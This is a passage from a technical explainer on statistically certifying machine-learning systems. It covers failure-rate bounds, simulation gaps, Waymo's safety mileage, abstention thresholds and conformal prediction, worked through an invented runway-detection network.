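He and colleagues recommend these methods and also discuss extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses. For cars, engineers can record the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it, then estimate how often that time would fall below zero, which means a crash. The theory predicts the form of the distribution of extremes only under certain conditions, which He and colleagues warn are often not met in practice. Engineers can't check the extrapolation at ultra-low rates without seeing the rare crashes themselves, the same obstacle that Butler and Finelli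 found with trends in bug repairs.

### The gap between simulation and reality

He and colleagues combine the possible errors in one inequality. They set aside any scenarios that engineers have proved safe. For the remainder, the true failure rate is below the limit if

measured failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < ε

The measured rate comes from simulation. The sampling error is the difference between that rate and the one an unlimited number of simulated tests would give. The system gap is the change in the failure rate caused by simulating the system, for example with an idealised camera, instead of using the real one. The environment gap is the change caused by simulating the conditions, for example with haze that is too uniform or too rare. Developers usually don't know whether a gap makes the real system better or worse, so the inequality counts every gap as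 making it worse.

As an invented example, the runway network might have a measured failure rate of 0.3%, a sampling error of 0.2%, a system gap of 0.2% and an environment gap of 0.2%. These add up to 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit. More simulated tests can shrink only the sampling error. Even with no sampling error and a measured rate of zero, the developers could not claim a failure rate below 0.4%, the sum of the two gaps.

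Sampling error is the only one of the three errors that engineers can rigorously bound for complex systems today. He et al. suggest using a normal approximation based on the central limit theorem, but the exact binomial bound is safer when failures are few. Importance sampling needs a bound that accounts for the weights.

He and colleagues say the system gap is hard to calculate because engineers have limited information about the real system and the gap has many sources. Engineers can estimate it by repeating simulated scenarios with real equipment, but a tight bound takes many repetitions. If the real and simulated systems agree on success or failure in all n randomly chosen scenarios, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound on how often they disagree. Showing a gap of at most 0.1% at 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 matched pairs, the same number of tests needed to show a failure rate of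 at most 0.1% directly.

The environment gap is even harder to bound, because engineers would have to compare the simulated distribution of scenarios with the real one, and both are high-dimensional and irregular. He and colleagues propose estimating the ratio between the two densities, and treat this as a research problem. Developers can avoid both gaps by testing the real system on independent samples of real operation, but they then need the original number of tests.

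### What robotaxi mileage supports

The largest published record of this kind comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo announced the results on 24 September 2026.

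The published reductions imply the crash counts below. The upper limits are at 95% confidence and use the Poisson version of the exact bound, which suits events per mile. The human benchmark is for surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for where the taxis drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes per million miles | Upper limit | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
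| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |

The data therefore support a rate of at most one crash with a serious injury or death per 35 million miles. At 25 mph that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. The data are strong evidence of an improvement on human drivers, but the rate they support is still about 700 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

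Waymo's record can't yet support a claim about deaths alone, and the company does not make one. Even if none of the three most serious crashes was fatal, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death. Their benchmark also includes freeways and every type of motor vehicle, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets.

The evidence for single cities is weaker than the percentages make it look. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. The zero-failure rule gives upper limits of 0.04 per million miles in Los Angeles (human benchmark 0.15), 0.14 in Austin (0.17) and 0.35 in Atlanta (0.22). The limit is well below the benchmark in Los Angeles and just below it in Austin. In Atlanta it is above the benchmark, so the data there are compatible with a rate worse than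 that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have only about two such crashes over that distance at their average rate across the four cities.

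IIHS had to decide which crashes to count, because companies report minor scrapes that most drivers would not. Across all companies, its researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough to count, so the overall rate depends heavily on their criterion. They could not calculate rates for other operators because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Empty cars could make Waymo look safer than it is. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from regulators' data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The serious-injury comparison may be biased against Waymo, because its human benchmark is not corrected for unreported crashes.

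Waymo's totals also combine many software versions, so they bound the current version's failure rate only if it is at least as safe as its predecessors were on average. They provide little evidence about freeways, snow or cities outside the five areas. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by test results and other evidence. It then uses the mileage to check that decision, but does not treat the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

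## Choosing a confidence threshold below which the system abstains

A network whose failure rate is too high over all its inputs may still meet the required limit on the inputs where it is most confident. In selective prediction, the system therefore accepts an output only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the input to a person or another system. C. K. Chow studied this idea in 1957 for character recognition.

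Two quantities describe such a system:

acceptance rate = P(score ≥ threshold)

failure rate among accepted inputs = P(failure and score ≥ threshold) / P(score ≥ threshold)

Most papers call the acceptance rate "coverage" and the failure rate among accepted inputs "selective risk". Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Suppose the runway network fails on 150 of the 10,000 calibration images, or 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit. The 7,000 images with the highest scores contain 50 of those failures (0.71%), and the top 6,000 contain 25 (0.42%). Both observed rates are below 1%, but developers who compare many thresholds on the same images will tend to pick one whose observed failure rate is low partly by chance. They need a bound on selective risk that accounts for this selection.

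### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, published an algorithm that chooses a threshold and bounds the failure rate in one procedure. They named it Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It needs a trained network, a confidence score, a limit ε, a value for δ and m labelled calibration images. It works as follows:

1. Sort the images from the lowest confidence score to the highest.
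2. Set the number of steps to k = ⌈log₂ m⌉, which is how many halvings reduce the list to a single image. The search range starts as the whole list.
3. Use the score of the image in the middle of the range as the threshold.
4. Count the images that reach this threshold and the failures among them.
5. Calculate the exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate from these two counts, with δ/k in place of δ.
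6. If the upper limit is below ε, move to the half of the range with lower scores, so as to accept more images. Otherwise, move to the half with higher scores.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until k thresholds have had their turn, then return the last threshold and its upper limit.

For 10,000 images, log₂ m is 13.3, so the search takes 14 steps and each step uses 0.001/14, or about 0.00007. The first threshold accepts 5,000 images. If it passes, the second accepts 7,500, and if that fails, the third accepts 6,250.

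A threshold that accepts 7,000 images with 50 failures has an observed failure rate of 0.71%, but it fails the 1% target because the exact binomial upper limit is about 1.18%. A threshold that accepts 6,000 images with 25 failures passes because its upper limit is about 0.83%.

Step 7 may return an upper limit above ε, because the last threshold the search tries may be one that failed. Developers should therefore keep the last threshold that passed. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the 14 upper limits are meant to hold simultaneously. If each has at most a δ/14 chance of being wrong, the chance that any is wrong is at most δ.

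That argument is not quite complete, because it treats the 14 thresholds as fixed beforehand. Every threshold after the first depends on the results of earlier tests, so the search could visit almost any position in the list. Dividing by 14 is still enough if the true failure rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. Wrongly failing a threshold then only makes the search stricter. The only harmful error is wrongly passing one of the 14 thresholds the search would visit if every test gave the right answer. If the failure rate goes up and down, the developers would be safer dividing δ among all the thresholds they might have tested.

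### The 2017 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on three standard image benchmarks, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With a 1% target, it accepted 78.6% of the held-out test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network accepted only 21.3% of test images with a 2% target and was wrong on 1.87% of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. With a 2% target, a ResNet-50 network accepted 59.4% of test images and was wrong on 1.89% of them. Nobody had previously offered such a guarantee for deep networks.

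However, the bounds in their tables are tighter than the algorithm should give. For CIFAR-10, they report that the network accepted 78.2% of about 5,000 calibration images with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,900 images. The exact upper limit with δ/13 is about 1.5%, but the paper lists 0.99%, which these counts support at only about 88% confidence. The same calculation for the ImageNet result gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. The test errors stayed below the targets, so the thresholds worked on those images, but the published counts don't support the claim of 99.9% confidence.

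### Thresholds as hypotheses

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turns the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. The developers list candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate among accepted inputs is above ε. The p-value is the probability that a network failing at exactly the rate ε would do at least as well as this one. For 7,000 accepted images with 50 failures it is 0.7%, and for 6,000 with 25 failures about one in four million. If the p-value is small enough, the developers reject the null hypothesis and certify the threshold.

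For a single threshold, this is the exact binomial bound in another form, since the p-value is below δ precisely when the upper limit is below ε. The benefit comes from the large statistical literature on running many tests at once. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of tests. For the runway network, the correction affects how many failures the developers can allow among 6,000 accepted images:

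| Thresholds tested | δ for each test | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed beforehand | 0.001 | 37 |
| 14, as in the binary search | 0.00007 | 32 |
| 1,000, on a fixed grid | 0.000001 | 26 |
| All 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 24 |

The threshold with 25 failures passes in every row except the last. Testing a thousand thresholds instead of one lowers the number of failures allowed by 11, a modest reduction given how many more thresholds the developers can choose from.

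They can avoid even that drawback by choosing the threshold on separate development data and using the calibration set for one test at the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies selective prediction to written mathematics, proves both versions and stresses that the second holds only if the two datasets are kept separate. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for calibration.

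Fixed sequence testing is another way to keep the full δ. The developers order the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually from the strictest to the most permissive, and test each at δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The strictest thresholds accept very few images, and any that accepts fewer than 688 will fail the runway test even with no errors, so starting with one would end the sequence immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues met a similar problem on ImageNet and dropped all thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

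The developers may choose any threshold the procedure has certified, even using the same data to choose, because the guarantee covers the whole certified set. They would normally take the one that accepts the most images. The method also handles several limits at once. The runway developers could require at most 1% failures and at most 0.1% gross errors, such as reporting a taxiway as the runway. A threshold then passes only if the larger of its two p-values is small enough.

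When there are several settings to choose and several limits to meet, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the Bonferroni correction makes each test much stricter. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses one part of the data to find the combinations that no other combination beats on every objective, and to rank them from most to least promising. It then runs a fixed sequence test in that order on the other part.

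### Guarantees on average and losses that rise and fall

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It starts from a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an output is, and requires that the loss never increases as a setting θ increases. For example, the more pixels a system marks as tumour in a scan, the fewer tumour pixels it misses. The method picks the smallest θ for which

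(ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on calibration example i. The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next input. The expected loss on that input is then at most ε, but only as an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn.

The failure rate among accepted inputs does not meet the requirement, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose a system accepts 100 images and fails only on the one with the highest confidence score. If a stricter threshold removes 50 of the correct images, the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. For losses like this, the original rule can miss its target by any amount.

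*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases. For selective prediction, the loss is 0 for a correct accepted output, 1 for a wrong accepted output and ε for an abstention. The average loss is at most ε exactly when the failure rate among accepted inputs is at most ε. Raising the threshold turns some accepted outputs into abstentions, which raises the loss from 0 to ε for correct outputs and lowers it from 1 to ε for wrong ones, so the average can move either way.

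The extension replaces steady decrease with stability, meaning that leaving out one data point should hardly change the result. If leaving out a point raises the average loss by at most β, the developers can aim for ε − β and the guarantee holds at ε. For selective prediction, Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 × max(ε, 1−ε) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the sorted list that the threshold moves when any one data point is left out. With 10,000 images and ε = 0.01, an average K of 5 makes β about 0.1%, which the runway developers could afford. An average K of 50 would use up the entire 1%. K is small if the score ranks well, so that the running failure rate crosses the limit once and moves away from it. It is large if the failure rate hovers near the limit over a long stretch of the list.

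Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data, and notes that nobody has yet proved guarantees for this estimate. An ImageNet experiment with 1,000 calibration images, a target accuracy of 90% among accepted images and 100 repetitions gave an estimated β of 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, run at 90% confidence, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between repetitions.

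In the runway example, with 6,000 accepted images, the uncorrected average rule allows 60 failures, or about 50 with β = 0.1%. The 14-step search allows 32. If a threshold produces 60 failures in 6,000 images, there is a roughly even chance that its true failure rate is above 1%. Like a hospital that calibrates once, developers who install one network in a fleet of aircraft would then have that higher failure rate on every flight.

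A guarantee on the average error rate makes more sense when someone repeats a task many times with fresh data. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a model to label large datasets and sends the doubtful items to people. The method compares the uncertainty of each new label with that of labels known to be wrong, and accepts the new label if few of the wrong ones had equally low uncertainty. It then adjusts for the number of items in the batch. On a set of difficult mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.32% for a competing method. The error rate in a single batch may exceed 5%, but a company that labels hundreds of batches can expect the average to stay below it.

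### Thresholds tuned without a bound

Many developers skip the bound and choose the most permissive threshold whose observed failure rate is within the limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often the true failure rate then exceeds the limit. In simulations with 200 calibration points and a 5% limit, it did so in 49–73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On two real tasks, detecting faulty machines by their sound and detecting AI-generated images, the failure rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the limit in up to 68% of random data splits.

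This is expected because, if the developers stop where the observed rate meets the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Searching over many thresholds also makes them more likely to pick one whose observed rate is low by chance. On the same real data, the methods with a proper bound exceeded the limit in 2 of 3,000 runs, well within the 10% that Zhou and Wang allowed.

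The choice of bound also affects how much data a threshold needs to pass. Hoeffding's inequality, which is popular, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate. It is valid but loose when the limit is small, and in eight of Zhou and Wang's nine simulated settings no threshold passed with it. For a threshold in the runway network's 14-step search to pass, the exact binomial bound requires 950 accepted images without a failure, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 47,700, nearly five times as many as the developers have.

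### Scores that rank badly and errors made with confidence

These guarantees hold even when the confidence score is poor, but a poor score can make the system abstain too often or leave the bound far above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet. The first was the network's largest output after scaling the outputs to add up to 1. The second, called MC-dropout, measured how much the answer varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the system accepted 60% of images, its error rate on them was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

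*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of scores on the task of identifying molecules from mass spectra. Its network predicts which chemical substructures a molecule contains, then ranks candidate molecules by how well they match. The paper rates each score on a scale where 0 means it rejects all the wrong answers first and 1 means it does no better than rejecting at random. Uncertainty about the substructures was rated 0.92, and uncertainty about the ranking of candidates was rated 0.35. A network can predict the substructures with high confidence and still be unable to separate two similar candidates.

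The runway developers could make the same mistake by using a score for whether the image contains a runway. That score may be a poor predictor of whether the reported position is within tolerance, which their failure criterion measures.

Recalibrating confidence scores does not, on its own, fix a bad ranking. Developers often recalibrate scores so that, for instance, answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the scores stay in the same order, the 6,000 most confident images are the same as before, and so are the failures among them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the gap between real and ideal abstention to five sources of error and reaches the same conclusion about calibration.

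Confident errors are the worst case, because raising the threshold discards correct answers and keeps the errors. Suppose the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway in 100 of the 10,000 images, and gives these errors its highest scores. If the system accepts 5,000 images, those errors alone make the failure rate 2%. If it accepts only 1,000, they make it 10%. Developers have to remove these errors by changing the network or adding another check, such as comparing the reported position with satellite navigation.

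### Conditions in which accepted outputs still fail too often

Since the limit applies to an average, a threshold can meet it even when the failure rate in one condition is much higher. If 300 of the 6,000 accepted runway images show haze and 20 of the 25 failures are among them, the failure rate is 6.7% in haze and 0.09% in clear air.

Zhou and Wang found this pattern in their detector of AI-generated images. They used a mixture of images from seven generators to set one threshold, aiming to accept at most 20% of fakes as real. The error rate was 0–2% for BigGAN and GLIDE but 23–30% for Midjourney and VQDM.

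One remedy is to calibrate each group separately and apply the strictest resulting threshold to every input, but the system may then abstain much more often. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, the remedy cut the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. Each group had fewer calibration points, which loosened its bound, and the hardest group set the threshold for all the others. If the aircraft can reliably detect haze, the runway developers could do better by using one threshold in haze and another in clear air. They would still need more data, since 300 hazy images are too few to support a 1% limit at 99.9% confidence, even if none of them produces a failure.

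### When no threshold qualifies

Sometimes no threshold meets the limit. Zhou and Wang's detectors of faulty machines ranked a faulty recording above a normal one only 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With limits of up to 20%, the methods with a valid bound abstained on almost everything. Jürgens and colleagues got a similar result using Selection with Guaranteed Risk at 99.9% confidence. Their network's top-ranked molecule was correct for only 13% of spectra, so the algorithm could accept only a small fraction of spectra at any useful limit. When they counted an answer as correct if the true molecule was among the top 20, and allowed a 50% failure rate, the algorithm accepted up to 87% of spectra.

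The 17,556 spectra in the test set come from only 2,998 molecules. If Jürgens and colleagues put spectra of the same molecule in both the calibration and evaluation halves, the result applies to new spectra of those molecules and may not carry over to new molecules.

A system that always abstains satisfies any limit on accepted failures, so a useful guarantee should include a minimum acceptance rate. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the failure rate, the acceptance rate and the net benefit of using the system together. They train on one part of the data, choose candidate thresholds on a second and compute the certificate on a third, which they use only once. If no candidate satisfies the limits, their algorithm returns "infeasible" instead of the least bad threshold. On one image-segmentation dataset, their bound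 certified acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than a simpler Hoeffding-based method could, but on another the Hoeffding-based method did better.

For the runway network, 6,000 accepted images out of 10,000 support a claim that the system will accept at least about 58% of images in use. An assessor should also check which images it rejects. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to be artificially unsure about chosen inputs, and so refuse service to particular people while the model's accuracy stays high. A bound on accepted failures would not reveal these refusals.

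If the runway network fails at every threshold, its developers can collect more calibration images, improve the network or remove difficult conditions from the operating environment. They should also count their attempts. If they retrain and test on fresh images ten times, each time with δ = 0.001, the chance that some inadequate version passes can be as high as 1%, so they should then claim at most 99% confidence in the certificate.

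## Putting error bounds around outputs with conformal prediction

A confidence threshold determines which outputs a system accepts, but it does not show how far an accepted output may be from the truth. Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each output, giving an interval or region for a number and a set of possible labels for a classifier. Developers choose the miss rate α, the permitted probability that the set leaves out the true value. Coverage here means the probability that the set contains the true value, not the acceptance rate.

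The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained network unchanged:

1. Choose an error score, a number that grows as an output gets further from the truth. For the runway network, this could be the distance in metres between the reported and true positions.
2. Run the network on n calibration images and calculate the score for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
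4. Take the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the bound.
5. For a new image, return every position whose score would be within the bound.

Suppose the runway developers use 1,000 calibration images and α = 5%. Since 1,001 × 0.95 is 950.95, the bound is the 951st smallest error. If that error is 8 m (an invented figure), the system returns a circle of radius 8 m around each reported position.

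### Why the bound holds

The error on a new image and the 1,000 calibration errors make 1,001 errors. If the images are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is within the bound exactly when it is among the 951 smallest, which has a probability of 951/1,001, or just over 95%.

The same argument works for any n and α, and gives

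1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The lower limit also holds when some errors are equal. The extra 1 in n+1 accounts for the new image. Without it, the developers would use the 950th error, which gives 94.9% coverage. With fewer than 19 calibration images and α = 5%, the required position is past the end of the list, so the only valid bound is infinite.

The proof makes no assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors, as *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but with a wider margin. However, the proof requires the calibration images and the new image to come from the same conditions. Developers can reweight the errors for a known change in conditions or adjust the bound during operation, but both methods require information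 beyond the calibration set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. If the score is the error in metres, the runway system has the same 8 m margin at every distance, which may be far too wide close to the runway. If the score is the error as an angle, the margin in metres shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label. Developers have to choose the score and the network before they use the calibration data. If they calibrate two networks and keep the one with the smaller errors on those images, the proof no longer applies.

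### Coverage for one calibration set

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. The true coverage for one set is the share of future errors that are smaller than the 951st smallest of its 1,000 calibration errors. If the images are independent and there are no ties, the same share computed for each calibration error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The true coverage is therefore the 951st smallest of 1,000 independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution.

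That distribution has a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. For 95% of calibration sets, the true coverage is between about 93.6% and 96.3%. It is below 95% for about 48% of them, so developers who need at least 95% coverage have only a slightly better than even chance of getting it from the one set they have.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples as enough for most purposes, but stricter requirements take more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) reports that developers need 3,132 examples for a 99% chance that the true coverage is within one percentage point of 95%, and 12,578 for the same chance of being within half a point.

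Marques derives the same Beta distribution assuming only that the data are exchangeable, but the distribution then applies only to future data from the same sequence, such as further frames from a single approach.

### Choosing a stricter rank

Developers can get a guarantee for their own calibration set by using a larger error as the bound. The error in position k gives too little coverage only if at least k of the calibration errors are smaller than the value that 95% of all future errors stay below. They therefore choose the smallest k for which

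Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n,i) (1−α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

For 1,000 images and α = 5%, this gives:

| Guarantee | Position of the bound | Calibration errors above it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage on average | 951 | 49 |
| At least 95% coverage, at 95% confidence | 962 | 38 |
| At least 95% coverage, at 99% confidence | 966 | 34 |
| At least 95% coverage, at 99.9% confidence | 971 | 29 |

This is the exact binomial bound used in reverse. Developers fix the failure rate and calculate the error tolerance, instead of fixing the tolerance and calculating a limit on the failure rate. For the original runway target of 1% failures at 99.9% confidence, up to 70 of 10,000 images can fail, so the bound would be the 9,930th smallest error. If that error is within the required tolerance, the network meets its target without abstaining.

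Vovk (2012) proved this two-part guarantee in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. He also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but at α = 5% and 99.9% confidence it requires more than 1,381 images to produce any bound, while the exact formula requires 135.

The stricter rank does not fix full conformal prediction, a variant that uses all the labelled data for both fitting and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has 95% coverage on average, but for nearly 5% of large datasets, the prediction sets miss every new value. They designed the score to fail this way, and they expect more ordinary scores to behave better.

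### Why no method can cover every input separately

A bound with the right coverage for its calibration set may still fail on particular kinds of image. A guarantee for each image separately would prevent this, but Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that without further assumptions such a guarantee makes the prediction sets uselessly large.

Suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage for every image, whatever the distribution of the data. Take any image x and any runway position y, even one 500 m to the left of the real runway. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability η, the camera produces exactly image x and the runway is at y.

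Camera images practically never repeat, so the probability of getting exactly image x in the real world is zero. In the second world, x therefore always comes with y, and the method must include y in its set for x at least 95% of the time. But the probability that n labelled images from the second world contain x is at most nη. If η is small enough, the developers' data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method must also include y about 95% of the time in the real world.

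The argument works for every y, so the set for x must contain each possible position with 95% probability, and its expected size is infinite. For a classifier with ten labels, the set would contain at least 9.5 labels on average. A method that ignored the image and returned all ten labels 95% of the time and none otherwise would do as well.

The result applies even if the real data are well behaved, because the method must also work for distributions that are not. Developers can avoid it by making assumptions about the distribution. Vovk mentions useful methods for data that follow a linear model with Gaussian noise, but such a model would be hard to justify for camera images.

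### What grouping by condition recovers

Developers can guarantee coverage within groups they define beforehand by calculating a separate bound for each group from its own calibration images. This works because each group contains enough images to rank a new one against. Researchers call the general method Mondrian conformal prediction.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 runway images show clear air and 100 show haze, and the single 8 m bound misses 2% of the clear images and 32% of the hazy ones, for an overall miss rate of 5%. If the developers set separate bounds, they use the 856th smallest clear-air error, perhaps 6 m, and the 96th smallest haze error, perhaps 25 m. Each group then has 95% coverage on average. With only 100 hazy images, however, the true coverage in haze has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the sample is too small to set any bound at 99.9% confidence.

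The aircraft must also identify which group a new image belongs to, unless the groups are based on the true label. In that case, the system can test each possible label against the calibration examples with that label. In a spam filter, for example, developers can set one miss rate for genuine email and another for spam.

Barber and colleagues extend the method to overlapping groups by using the largest bound among all the groups that contain the new input. They also show that if an image has more than about twice as many pixel values as there are labelled examples, no method based on exchangeability alone can guarantee coverage among all images similar to a given one any better than by widening every interval. Here, similar images are those within some distance of each other when each pixel value is treated as a coordinate. Most camera images have far more pixel values than this limit, so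 developers need a short list of conditions, such as haze or low sun, rather than a general notion of similarity.

### A test on runway images

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to runway detection in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. Their networks draw a box around the runway, and a later stage crops the image to that box and locates the runway's corners. If the box cuts off a corner, the estimate of the aircraft's position can be unreliable.

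Two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, were trained on 11,546 synthetic images from the LARD dataset. The conformal experiments used part of a separate set of 2,315 real and synthetic images. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%.

For each side of the box, the error score was how far the true runway extended beyond the prediction. The target was 70% coverage, so they divided the 30% miss rate equally among the four sides. They then widened each box either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to its size:

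| Detector | Type of margin | Measured coverage | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceeded the target, probably because a box often misses on several sides at once. Dividing the miss rate by four allows for the case where misses never coincide. The developers could avoid the excess by using the largest of the four errors as a single score, but every side would then get the same margin.

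The experiment shows that small margins can correct a fault that the usual measure does not reveal. But 70% coverage falls well short of what a landing system needs, because up to three boxes in ten may cut off part of the runway. For 95% coverage, each side of the box would need 98.75% coverage, and its margin would depend on much rarer errors. The measured coverage may also overstate coverage on new approaches if frames from one approach appeared in both the calibration and test data.

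The guarantee also covers only boxes that Zouzou and colleagues could pair with a true runway, so it does not apply to runways the detector missed. *SCORE* (2026), which uses conformal margins to keep a flying robot away from obstacles, has the same restriction. It claims coverage only for space the sensors can see, because a margin around detected obstacles cannot account for an undetected one.

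### When the sets are too wide to use

How wide an error bound can acceptably be depends on how the next part of the system uses it. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) bounds the error in the estimated position of the drogue, the basket that a refuelling probe has to enter, and gives that bound to the docking planner as a safety margin. If the margin is larger than the room available, the planner can't find a safe path. The bound also applies to only one estimate at a time, so covering a whole manoeuvre requires a bound over the entire trajectory.

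Rare large errors are a common cause of wide sets. Suppose the runway network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in 1% of images, each time with an error of 150 m. At α = 5%, the permitted misses can include all of those images, so the bound can stay at 8 m. At α = 0.5%, the permitted misses can't include them all, so the bound jumps to 150 m and is useless for landing. The 8 m bound was correct, but it didn't limit how large a miss could be. While such errors remain, no choice of rank can make both the miss rate and the margin small.

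Sets also become too wide when the network is weak, when a group has few calibration images, or when the developers ask for very high confidence. If the score adapts to the image, the developers may prefer to have the system abstain whenever the set is too wide. But the guarantee then has to hold for the images the system accepts, rather than for all images. Suppose 49 of the 1,000 calibration errors exceed the 8 m bound, and 40 of those come from the 500 images the system would accept. The miss rate on accepted images is then about 8% instead of 5%.

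### Abstaining first and then giving a set

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, a paper first released in December 2025, deal with this by calibrating the sets only on accepted inputs. Their exact version works as follows for a system that should accept at least 70% of images:

1. Put the new image's confidence score together with the 1,000 calibration scores, and set the threshold so that at least 70% of the 1,001 images pass.
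2. If the new image does not pass, abstain.
3. If it passes, discard the calibration images that did not, and calculate the conformal bound from the rest.

The new image helps set the threshold in the same way as every calibration image, so the accepted images remain exchangeable and the ranking argument still applies. If 700 calibration images pass, the bound is the 666th smallest of their errors, which leaves 34 errors above it. The formula printed in the paper would leave 35, giving average coverage of only 94.9%.

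The system has to repeat this calculation for every new image. A second version sets the threshold and the bound once, and gives a guarantee at confidence 1−δ. It calculates a lower limit on the acceptance rate and an upper limit on the probability that an image is both accepted and missed, and requires the upper limit to be at most α times the lower limit.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 photographs and on retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease. Both met their targets of at most 10% average loss and a 70% acceptance rate, and accepted images had much smaller sets than rejected ones. The sets in the second version were still large, with about 2.5 of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and 2.6 of the five severity grades, and a doctor would learn little from a set that contains half the possible grades.

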